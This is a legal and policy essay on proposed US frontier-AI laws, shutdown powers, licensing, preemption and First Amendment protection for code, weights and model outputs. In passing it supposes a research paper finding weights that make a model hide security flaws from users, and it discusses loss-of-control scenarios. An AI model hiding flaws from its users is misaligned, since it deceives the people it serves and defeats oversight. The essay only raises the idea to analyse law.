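House members Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a developer to take any of these steps, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

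The power applies in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). This definition fits July's attack on Hugging Face well but fits the Fable 5 dispute poorly, because there the government feared that people would misuse a model that did what they asked. A law built around loss of control would not cover a model that helps a criminal by following instructions.

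Lieu says the country needs the law to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism is the most useful part of the proposal, since an emergency order achieves little if a developer can't carry it out. Developers can mostly shut down hosted models already.

The same shutdown duty could amount to a ban on open-weight release. A developer can't shut down copies on other people's servers, so it could never publish a covered model's weights unless the law made an exception. If Congress wants to ban some open-weight releases, it should do so expressly and state the level of danger at which the ban applies. Otherwise, the shutdown duty should apply only to copies the developer controls.

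### Approval before release

Full licensing, which Mark and Scher compare with the approval of drugs and aircraft, would let an agency refuse to approve a model when tests are inconclusive. The Commerce Secretary has no case for an emergency order on the same evidence, so the model stays available.

Requiring approval before release, as with new drugs, is attractive for open weights because nobody can recall them once they are published. But the US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide urgent drug applications within about six months of accepting them, and ordinary ones within about ten. Open models are only months behind closed ones in hacking, so an agency that slow might still be reviewing an American model when a Chinese developer published an equally capable one.

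Aircraft certification offers a better way to handle updates. A manufacturer gets approval for a design, then needs further approval only for significant changes. An AI agency could approve a model and ask for new tests when later training raised its scores past a set level. AI is harder to test, though, because users constantly find new uses for a general-purpose model, whereas engineers know roughly what an aircraft will have to do.

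Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model unless it files a yearly statement about its ownership and contacts and pays a fee. This resembles licensing but is much weaker, since Commerce can't refuse permission on the ground that it considers the model dangerous.

A mixed system would make more sense than licensing every release, because it would put the burden on the developer only where a mistake is irreversible. Developers could launch hosted models without approval, subject to emergency orders. They would need a permit to publish the weights of a model that scored above a set level on dangerous-capability tests. The agency would have perhaps 30 days to refuse the permit with reasons, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could publish.

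### Where the proposals stand

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced. The bill was still pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), although Subramanyam had been pressing for the committee to consider it that month.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

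| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, with later court review | In committee; no vote known |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk from one of three listed dangers | A judge, at the government's request | Under revision; no member known to have introduced it |
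| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control | Homeland Security Secretary | Introduced in July; no vote known |
| Sanders's bill | Superintelligence banned outright | Congress, with a new department to police the industry | Unveiled in September; no vote known |
| Full licensing | Unless the developer shows the model is safe | A licensing agency | Not part of the leading bills |

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats are set to control both chambers of the next Congress. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October. The FRONTIER Act has a good chance of returning, probably with changes, because it has sponsors from both parties.

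### How long the rules take to write

A new law may have little effect until an agency writes regulations to implement it. For a significant regulation, a White House office normally reviews the proposal for up to 90 days. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House may review the final version for up to another 90 days. If both reviews take the full time, these steps last 210 to 240 days. The agency also needs time to draft the rule and answer the comments, and a final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

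Frontier developers release models much faster than this. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 about two months after it announced Mythos Preview, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 16 weeks after it launched K3. Two or three generations of models could therefore come out while a regulation is under review. If Commerce had finished drafting a rule about Fable 5 on the day the model launched, 9 June 2026, the reviews and comments could have lasted until some time between 5 January and 4 February 2027.

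A regulation should set tests and procedures that will apply to future models, and leave decisions about named models to individual orders. An order against one developer isn't a regulation, so it needs no public comment period.

The FRONTIER Act mostly follows this approach. The Secretary could issue emergency orders without waiting for any regulations. But the bill gives officials only 180 days to finish three sets of rules, when full reviews and the shortest comment period would take 210 days. Very large developers would not need to hire a licensed assessor until a year after Commerce first licensed one with room for new clients. Even if officials met the deadline and licensed such an assessor the same day, the duty might not begin until about 18 months after the law passed.

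Agencies can sometimes skip the comment period, for example when they have "good cause" to find that asking for comments would be impracticable or against the public interest. An imminent attack might qualify, but courts read this exception narrowly and are unsympathetic when the agency caused the urgency by waiting. They can also strike down a rule that wrongly skipped the comment period, which may delay the agency by much more than the two months it saved.

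The other main exception covers military and foreign affairs. It could apply to a rule denying frontier models to a hostile government's agencies, especially if public debate would harm negotiations. A licence requirement for every American release would fit this exception badly, even if officials justified it partly by competition with China. Unlike ECRA, the FRONTIER Act requires officials to follow the ordinary rulemaking statute, so the usual exceptions would be available.

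### What states can stop

States have acted sooner than Congress, but mostly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. The state can fine a company that doesn't comply, but no agency can refuse permission for a release.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 appears to take a similar approach to the other two, and Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* groups all three as closely related frontier-safety laws. None of them seems to give a state direct power to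 take a dangerous model offline.

Trahan's summary names the three laws because the FRONTIER Act is meant to override them. Lawyers call it preemption when a valid federal law overrides a state law. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' June draft limited preemption to three years, but the bill introduced in July has no end date. California might argue that the word "new" leaves its existing duties in place. But the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, which suggests that it is meant to cover those already in force.

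A state law requiring approval before release would probably be invalid under the bill, because the bill's section on audits mentions requirements to obtain certification "or other approval". It is less clear whether a simple ban on releasing certain models would be invalid, since it requires neither disclosure nor an audit. A developer challenging the ban would have to argue that it interfered with the federal emergency system. If Congress wants one national decision on whether Americans can use a model, it should say so more clearly.

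States would keep their general laws, including those on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so California could probably continue its case against OpenAI. They could also regulate how people use AI, protect children and choose which models their own agencies buy. Under the bill, state attorneys general who opt in could ask a court to make developers follow the federal rules on reporting and assessment, but only the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order.

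The Constitution's commerce clause gives Congress power over interstate trade. Even without a federal statute, courts read the clause as stopping states from favouring local companies or placing clearly excessive burdens on business elsewhere. This limit is weaker than developers sometimes suggest. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

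By the same reasoning, Illinois could probably forbid any company, in or out of state, to sell Illinois customers access to a dangerous hosted model. The host could still serve customers elsewhere. A state ban on publishing weights would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because a developer can't reliably keep published files out of a single state. If Illinois punished a California company for posting weights on a public website, it would in effect be deciding what people across the country could download.

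## Deciding whether weights, code and model access are protected speech

Even if Congress clearly authorised a restriction, a developer or user could challenge it under the First Amendment. A judge would first have to decide whether the restriction affects speech at all, a question lawyers call "coverage". Strict or intermediate scrutiny applies only if the restriction does affect speech, and the government may still win by passing the relevant test.

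An order restricting a frontier model may affect only its source code, its weights, its outputs or users' access to it. The free-speech argument is different for each, so some may be protected and others not.

### Source code

Source code has a claim to First Amendment coverage because people can read it. Programmers write it in languages such as C or Python and use it to explain methods to each other more precisely than they could in English. The First Amendment covers scientific ideas even when they are written in notation that few people understand, such as equations. A government that stops a programmer from publishing source code therefore also stops the programmer from communicating the ideas in it.

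Daniel Bernstein made this argument in the 1990s. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had developed an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in a paper, in source code and in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish any of them, though it later exempted the paper. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that the licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

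The government had objected that source code, unlike a recipe, can control a machine without conveying anything to its user. Judge Betty Fletcher replied that a computer can't use source code until another program translates it, and that expression doesn't lose its protection by being partly functional. She also relied on unrebutted evidence from cryptographers that they used source code to state their ideas and test each other's work. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people who obtain it want to encrypt messages, not discuss the code.

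Snuffle was an unusually good test case for Bernstein. He had left out an essential component, so the published code couldn't encrypt anything by itself, and he had written it partly to show that the export rules were absurd. Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow and that much software is surely not expressive.

Other judges can borrow the reasoning in Fletcher's opinion, but it is not binding precedent, even in the western states. The Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion in September 1999, as Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) records. The government then loosened its rules, and the court sent the case back in April 2000 without rehearing it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

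Two other appeals courts soon reached related conclusions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), law professor Peter Junger challenged the same encryption rules because he wanted to post code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores that most people can't read. It thought the code's function should matter only when judges weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

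*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, which the publisher Eric Corley had posted in both source code and object code. A federal statute banned distributing such tools. The Second Circuit treated both forms of code as speech when one programmer shares them with another, but it upheld the ban because it targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not any idea in the code. The court also held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech.

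These cases give AI developers a good argument that the code their engineers write is protected speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run models, because engineers write them as text and students learn similar ones in graduate courses. They add that limits on a company's proprietary code raise different concerns from limits on a professor's research.

### Files for printing guns

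The main recent cases concern Defense Distributed, a Texas company that in 2012 posted files for 3D-printing plastic guns. The State Department warned the company in 2013 that it might have broken export rules, and the company removed the files and later sued. A trial judge refused to block the rules while the case continued, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that decision. The government settled in 2018, so the courts never finally decided whether the files were speech. A second suit against the State Department also ended without resolving that question, because by then the Commerce Department had taken over the controls, as Pitman (2023) explained in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*.

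New Jersey had meanwhile made it a crime to distribute files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in February 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). Judge Cheryl Krause wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. Robbing a bank might be the best way to teach someone to rob one, she noted, but that doesn't make the robbery speech. She told judges to look at:

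- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- whether the code's purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what the code communicates, if anything.

The court did not decide whether gun files pass this test. Defense Distributed's complaint listed file types without explaining which ones the law restricted or what they communicated, and the company had declined a chance to add those facts. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protecting their code. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a post on a University of Richmond law journal's website, called it a new obstacle. Both descriptions are fair because the court accepted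 that code can be speech but required the publisher to prove that its code qualifies.

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's ruling. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that the ruling conflicts with *Junger*. Under *Junger*, it says, files that communicate something count as speech, and judges consider their function later. In September the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026).

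Krause's approach suits AI better in one respect, because a state shouldn't have to defend a ban on distributing ransomware as though it were a ban on pamphlets. But if a judge wrongly decides that something isn't speech, the free-speech case ends before the government has to show that the danger is real.

### Weights

A developer could argue that publishing weights is speech in three steps:

1. The First Amendment covers publishing information, even in a form that few people can read.
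2. Weights contain information about what a model learned in training, and researchers study them to find out how the model works.
3. A developer that posts weights publicly therefore communicates that information to anyone who wants to study it.

Mark and Scher reject the second step. Bernstein's colleagues could read and discuss Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. They argue that weights instruct a machine rather than communicate ideas between people. They conclude that weights resemble object code and that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect them.

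As part of their support for this, Mark and Scher mistakenly write that the Ninth Circuit found object code not to be expressive and declined to protect it. Fletcher wrote in a footnote that the court expressed "no opinion" on object code, because Snuffle involved none and neither side had offered evidence about its expressive uses. She did suggest that people write source code, unlike object code, partly for other people, which helps Mark and Scher's argument. But *Corley* treated object code as speech when programmers exchanged it.

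The comparison with object code is also imperfect. Object code is usually a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, so an expert can work backwards from it towards the programmer's method. Training produces weights without anyone choosing each number. This weakens a developer's claim to speech protection, because no engineer put a message into the numbers. But weights also have no readable original, so a researcher who wants to examine how the model works needs the weights themselves.

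A developer might borrow another of Defense Distributed's arguments, that its files only store information and can't make anything without other software, equipment and human judgment. Weights also need other software and hardware to run, but that doesn't prove they are speech. Krause compared computer code to navigational charts, which courts have treated more like a compass than a book because people rely on them as tools. Most people who download a model likewise want to use it and never look at the weights.

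Another argument is that publishing weights enables expression, because people can adapt a downloaded model and write with it in private. This better explains why many people value open weights, but it mainly supports users' access to a tool. A printing press also enables expression, but it is not a statement by its manufacturer.

Mark and Scher's conclusion is probably right for weights that a company posts mainly as a product, though the law is less settled than they suggest. Their rule is too broad for weights that scientists publish as part of their research. Under Krause's test, a scientist who shows that colleagues study the files to check a result would have a much stronger claim than a company that shows only that millions of people have downloaded its model.

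### A model's answers

A model's answers look more like speech than its weights do, because the answers are usually words or pictures that people understand. But the model has no constitutional rights, so a challenger must show that restricting its answers burdens a person's rights.

Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, argues from the rights of the person who reads the model's answer. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. Americans had a right to receive the material, regardless of whether the foreign authors had any rights. Mark and Scher report that Volokh makes the same point about the works of dead authors. If readers can have rights when the speaker has none, a law that stops a model from answering questions about politics burdens the people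 who would have read the answers.

Peter Salib, a law professor, disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that protected speech requires a communication from someone who has speech rights. Developers build a model to produce almost any text, including opinions the developers have never considered, so its answers aren't their message. They aren't the user's speech either, because asking a question doesn't make the reply your own. On this view *Lamont* doesn't support protecting them, since a person wrote the propaganda in that case. Mark and Scher similarly object that hearing a tree fall doesn't turn the crash into speech.

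Volokh's side has two good replies. First, a reader can learn as much from a model's explanation of a tax bill as from a columnist's, and a government that wanted to keep voters ignorant could do so by blocking either. Second, users often adopt what a model writes. If a candidate asks for a draft speech, then edits and delivers it, the result is plainly the candidate's speech, and a law against generating campaign speeches would interfere with it. Mark and Scher accept the second reply and think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create, even when the model doesn't produce quite what they intended.

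The two positions are closer in practice than they first appear. Salib would still give answers some protection, the weaker kind that courts give to tools and activities that help people speak, such as loudspeakers. A ban on answers that criticise the President would be hard to defend under either theory. But a rule against explaining how to culture a dangerous virus would be easier to defend under Salib's theory than under Volokh's, which would give readers a stronger claim against it.

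Developers can also claim that a model's answers reflect their own choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expressive. An AI developer that trains a model to follow written principles could say that it makes comparable choices. That argument is convincing against an order to change how the model answers questions about abortion, but much less so for an exploit that the developer tried to prevent the model from writing. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also suggested in *Moody* that the result might be different if a company left the choices to AI.

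Florida judge Anne Conway considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She argued that the chatbot was a defective product. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Conway let most of the case continue. She allowed the company to raise its users' rights but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

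The ruling gives Salib's view only limited support. Conway left open the possibility that answers can be speech, and she ruled before either side had presented evidence about how the model worked. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. The case also involved a company defending a product-liability claim, rather than users challenging a government order that cuts off a service. However, Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, which would help a developer challenge such an order.

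Under *Corley*, the commands an agent sends directly to a server to break into it would have no protection, because only a machine receives them. A model's explanation of a software flaw to an engineer is different because a person reads and considers it. A restriction on autonomous attacks therefore affects much less speech than a ban on discussing security flaws. Exploit code that a model writes for a person is harder to classify, since the recipient might be a researcher who studies it or a criminal who runs it without reading it.

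### A user's access

Cutting off someone's access to a model can make writing and research harder, even though it doesn't ban any particular sentence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued after the June order that free expression requires access to AI tools. Building on the encryption cases, EFF argues that people need software to communicate and share technical knowledge, that courts recognised that export controls on encryption threatened those activities, and that limits on AI models raise the same concerns. EFF also objects that officials can easily abuse export controls imposed without clear, fair standards.

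The encryption cases only partly support EFF's conclusion. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code they had written themselves, whereas someone who uses Fable 5 isn't publishing it. *Corley* also shows that a court can call code speech and still uphold a ban on distributing it.

A general right to useful tools would also be far too broad. People use laptops to write, but an export control on laptops is not a censorship law. EFF itself accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation.

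Users have a better argument when the government singles out a tool that people use mainly for expression. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink, although neither is speech. In 2025 it upheld the law requiring TikTok's sale or ban, but assumed without deciding that the law's burden on the company and its users had to be justified under the First Amendment. Frontier models fall somewhere between newsprint and general-purpose tools such as laptops, because people use them to write essays but also to fix software and process invoices.

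How much an order restricts should therefore matter a great deal. The June shutdown affected novelists and historians who had no interest in hacking, whereas an order limited to exploits would not have taken away anything they needed for their work. The government could point out that rival models stayed available in June. That would be a reasonable argument against a novelist who could switch to one of them, but a weaker one against a researcher studying Fable 5 itself.

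Users' First Amendment claims depend partly on their nationality and location. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution, so Legion LegalTech's Canadian programmers in Canada couldn't rely on the First Amendment. A German student at an American university could still rely on it. Americans who lost access in June could argue that the order burdened them too, because Anthropic had no practical way to comply without cutting them off.

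The answer also depends on whose speech a model's output is. Fletcher held that export rules burdened Bernstein's own right to speak, even if only foreigners were barred from hearing him. If a model's output is partly the developer's speech, the developer can likewise object to losing its foreign audience. If the only protected interest is the reader's right to receive the output, an order that affects only foreigners abroad may not burden anyone who has First Amendment rights. A developer challenging such an order would therefore need to show that the output is partly its own speech, which Salib thinks it is not.

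### One model released three ways

Suppose an American laboratory trains a model that is good at finding software flaws, and a new law lets the Commerce Department block the model's release. The laboratory might publish the weights with a research paper, publish only the weights, or keep the weights and sell access to the model through an API.

| Release | Strongest free-speech claim | Main weakness |
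|---|---|---|
| Weights with a paper | The laboratory is publishing research, and readers need the weights to check it | An order could block the weights and leave the paper alone |
| Weights alone | Researchers can learn from the files | Most people download them only to run the model |
| API only | Users have a right to receive answers and use them in their own writing | No person composes the answers, and an order could block only the dangerous ones |

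The laboratory has its strongest case if the paper depends on the weights. Suppose the paper reports finding a group of weights that makes the model hide security flaws from its users. Other researchers would need the files to test that finding, much as cryptographers needed working code to test an encryption method. The government would reply that the laboratory can still describe its discovery in words. Fletcher rejected a similar argument in *Bernstein*, writing that the government couldn't justify reviewing economists' equations before publication merely because Adam Smith had managed without any.

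Releasing model weights with a paper shouldn't automatically make the weights protected speech. Otherwise any company could avoid a restriction by attaching a few pages of test scores to its download page. A judge should ask whether readers need those weights to understand or check the paper's claims. If a smaller model that can't write exploits would be enough, the company has a weaker free-speech claim to publish the dangerous one.

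If the laboratory posts only the weights, it has to use other evidence to show that it is communicating something. Under Krause's test, a download page that advertises speed and low running costs would suggest a functional product. Letters from researchers who plan to study the model's inner workings would help, but a court might then allow the laboratory to share the weights only with those researchers. *Junger* wouldn't settle the matter in the laboratory's favour, because the Sixth Circuit was discussing source code that people write and read.

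A laboratory that offers a model only through an API publishes neither code nor weights, so its free-speech claim rests on the model's answers and users' access to them. The claim is fairly strong against an order closing the whole service, because that order would stop a large amount of ordinary writing and research. An order requiring the laboratory to block working exploits would stop much less, and the laboratory would have to defend the value of those particular answers.

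Whichever route it chooses, the laboratory should describe in its complaint who uses the model or its files, what they learn or create, and exactly what the order prevents. Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit because it asserted that its files were expressive without explaining how.

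## Justifying a licence or ban under the free-speech clause

Once a court decides that a restriction on a frontier model burdens protected speech, the government has to justify the restriction with evidence. It has to prove the most when the restriction targets the content of speech or blocks publication in advance.

### Content or function

A volume limit on all loudspeakers is content-neutral, but one that applies only to loudspeakers at political rallies is content-based, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny to it. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court explained that a law with neutral wording also counts as content-based if the government can't justify the law without referring to what people say, or passed it because it disliked their message.

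The argument that a restriction targets only function worked in *Corley*, where the banned program unlocked DVDs whether or not anyone read its code. It failed in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the government argued that a law against giving terrorist groups "material support", including training and expert advice, regulated only conduct. The Supreme Court disagreed because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they told the groups. They could share general knowledge but not teach a specific skill.

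A compute threshold, such as a rule covering every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, is neutral in its wording because it doesn't depend on the content of the model's answers. The government's reasons for adopting it also matter. A court could treat the threshold as content-based if officials adopted it because they feared that the model would persuade voters. A fear that AI agents will break into computer networks, by contrast, has nothing to do with anyone's message.

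Lawmakers often have both content-based and content-neutral reasons for a law. In the TikTok case, the government wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' data and from secretly influencing which videos they saw. TikTok argued that the second aim was about content. The Court didn't decide which test applies to mixed aims, because the evidence showed that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. If Congress is worried about both hacking and propaganda, it should gather enough evidence to justify the law on hacking grounds alone.

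A test for biological-weapon assistance is probably content-based. Testers ask a model questions and score how much its answers would help someone make a weapon, so the result depends on what the answers teach, as in *Holder*. Mark and Scher see a real chance that courts would agree, and they advise policymakers to plan for strict scrutiny. The government could argue more strongly that the test is content-neutral if it measured whether an agent could carry out the dangerous work itself, for example by operating laboratory equipment.

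A ban on publishing the weights of any model above a compute threshold would probably be content-neutral, like the threshold itself. But it would block harmless models along with dangerous ones, so it might still fail intermediate scrutiny for restricting too much.

A narrow rule against dangerous biology answers therefore faces a harder test than a ban covering hundreds of subjects. Drafters shouldn't widen the rule to get the easier test, intermediate scrutiny, because a court applying it would ask why the government had restricted so much harmless speech.

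Critics also worry that mandatory safety tests would change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, because developers don't fully understand the side effects of training. Mark and Scher accept that this happens but distinguish it from deliberate censorship, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. The distinction is sound as long as the agency tests only for dangerous abilities. If it also scored a model's political opinions, it would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly lose.

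### The evidence in TikTok

About 170 million Americans used TikTok when Congress told its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or face a ban. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny because it treated the law as content-neutral.

The Supreme Court accepted evidence that TikTok collected extensive personal data and that Chinese law required ByteDance to assist the country's intelligence work. Officials feared that China would use the data to track federal employees, blackmail people or spy on companies. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to demand the data. The Court held that the government's prediction was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence and gave it considerable respect. It relied on the public record, not the classified evidence the government had filed in the lower court.

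The government could meet this standard for a model that is good at hacking by combining test results from simulated networks with evidence of real attacks, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. It should publish enough of the test results for a court to rely on them, which it did not do for Fable 5.

TikTok also argued that the law ignored other companies that collect data, and that milder measures would have worked. The Court rejected both arguments. Under intermediate scrutiny the government may deal with one part of a problem first, and it doesn't have to choose the mildest measure. But the restriction must still achieve something. If anyone can already download an equally capable Chinese model, the government would have to explain how blocking an American one makes attacks less likely.

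The comparison with TikTok has limits. TikTok could have kept operating under a new owner, with the same users posting the same videos, but a developer under a permanent ban on publishing weights has no similar way to comply and still publish. The Court also warned against reading its decision broadly.

### The evidence in Holder

The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights group, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to resolve disputes peacefully through international law and how to ask the United Nations for relief. The United States had designated the PKK a terrorist organisation, so this training was a crime.

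The Supreme Court applied a test more demanding than intermediate scrutiny and still upheld the law by six votes to three. It did not call the test strict scrutiny, but it later cited the case as one in which a restriction had survived strict scrutiny.

Everyone agreed that fighting terrorism was important enough to justify some restrictions, but they disagreed about whether training for peaceful purposes would help terrorists. The Court relied on a finding by Congress, and a sworn statement by a State Department official, that any contribution to these groups helps them commit crimes. It reasoned that outside help frees up a group's resources for violence and makes the group look legitimate. It also thought the PKK could use peace talks to buy time.

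The Supreme Court did not require the government to show that a particular lesson would lead to a particular attack, because hard evidence is difficult to get in national security matters and officials often have to act on informed judgment. It said judges should respect the government's view of the facts but decide for themselves what the First Amendment means. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent called for more specific evidence that this training would support terrorism.

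Mark and Scher compare publishing a dangerous model to supporting a terrorist group, since both give dangerous people resources they would otherwise lack. They add that *Holder* lets the government act on future harms without proving that an attack is imminent. They are right about the proof required, but the case gives less support to restricting open release, because the law covered only help given to designated groups or coordinated with them. The Court expressly declined to say that the government could restrict independent speech, even speech that benefits terrorists.

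A laboratory that posts weights for everyone is acting independently. *Holder* would support a much narrower rule, such as a ban on giving a designated terrorist group private access to a model or helping it fine-tune one.

Under strict scrutiny the government must also show that it has drawn the rule narrowly. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court doesn't demand perfection. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), for example, it upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money. They suggest basing an agency's tests on developers' own safety policies, which already identify the most serious risks. A rule against step-by-step help with making a listed pathogen more dangerous would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, but a rule against "advanced biology" would not, because it would also stop students and doctors from getting ordinary answers.

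### Bans on publication

Courts start with a strong presumption against any government attempt to stop a publication in advance. In the leading case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the government asked courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three.

The Court's joint opinion was only a few sentences long and didn't define what the government would have to prove. The well-known requirement of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only Justice Byron White joined. Mark and Scher present it as the Court's own rule. Justice William Brennan would have set an even stricter rule, requiring proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship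 at sea, and would not have allowed even a temporary order on weaker evidence.

This standard is very hard to meet for a model's weights, because the harm usually depends on what other people later do with them. A ban on releasing a model that speeds up skilled hackers probably wouldn't meet it. The government would have a better case if testers had shown that someone with ordinary laboratory skills could use the model to make a contagious virus, and the developer planned to post the weights the next day.

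A statute would help the government. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the government relied on the President's inherent powers, and Justice White objected partly because Congress had not authorised such orders. He left open whether a narrow law might make them permissible. An order under the FRONTIER Act would therefore be easier to defend than the Pentagon Papers injunction, although Congress can't lower the constitutional standard.

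White also noted that the government might be able to prosecute a newspaper after publication even if it couldn't block publication in advance. Congress could similarly make it a crime to recklessly publish weights that help people build biological weapons. That would avoid the presumption against prior restraints and might deter a large company, but the government couldn't recall the files once they were released.

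### The hydrogen bomb article

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a judge blocked *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only public sources, but the government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made the information secret anyway.

Judge Robert Warren read sworn statements from scientists and officials on both sides. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government, though the magazine's side had cited his own article on the bomb. He stated that the key design ideas in Morland's article were not in the public literature. Warren agreed, and found that the article could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he didn't think it would let someone build one at home.

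The judge distinguished the Pentagon Papers as history at least three years old that threatened mainly embarrassment. He also had a specific statute to apply. Above all, he reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might result in nuclear war. He issued the injunction in March 1979.

The secret then came out elsewhere. Scientists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing public sources that revealed it, and seven newspapers printed their letter. Another newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret. The government dropped the case, and an appeals court lifted the injunction, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. *The H-Bomb Case* recounts that *The Progressive* had been unable to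 publish the article for six months and nineteen days. The magazine then printed it exactly as Morland had written it.

The case is weak support for an order against an AI developer because it is a single trial judge's ruling that an appeals court later set aside. Warren's comparison of mistakes is still persuasive for a model that could cause mass deaths, because a laboratory can publish its weights later but can't take them back. It is much less persuasive for most hacking tools. An injunction also achieves little once other people know the secret, as the end of the case shows.

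### Licences and their safeguards

American courts worked out the rules for licensing speech when states censored films. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that the film would have been approved but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because a censor needs three safeguards:

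- The censor must prove that the law allows it to ban the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court.
- A court must give a prompt final decision.

Maryland's law had none of these. In the one reported case that gave timings, the first court ruling took four months and final approval on appeal took six. The Court worried that a censor's job encourages censorship, and that an exhibitor might drop a film to avoid a long lawsuit. Maryland's highest court had overturned the censors in every reported appeal.

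In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down Chicago's film licensing system. It held that 50 to 57 days was too long for officials to review a film before going to court, and that the system also failed to guarantee a prompt court decision.

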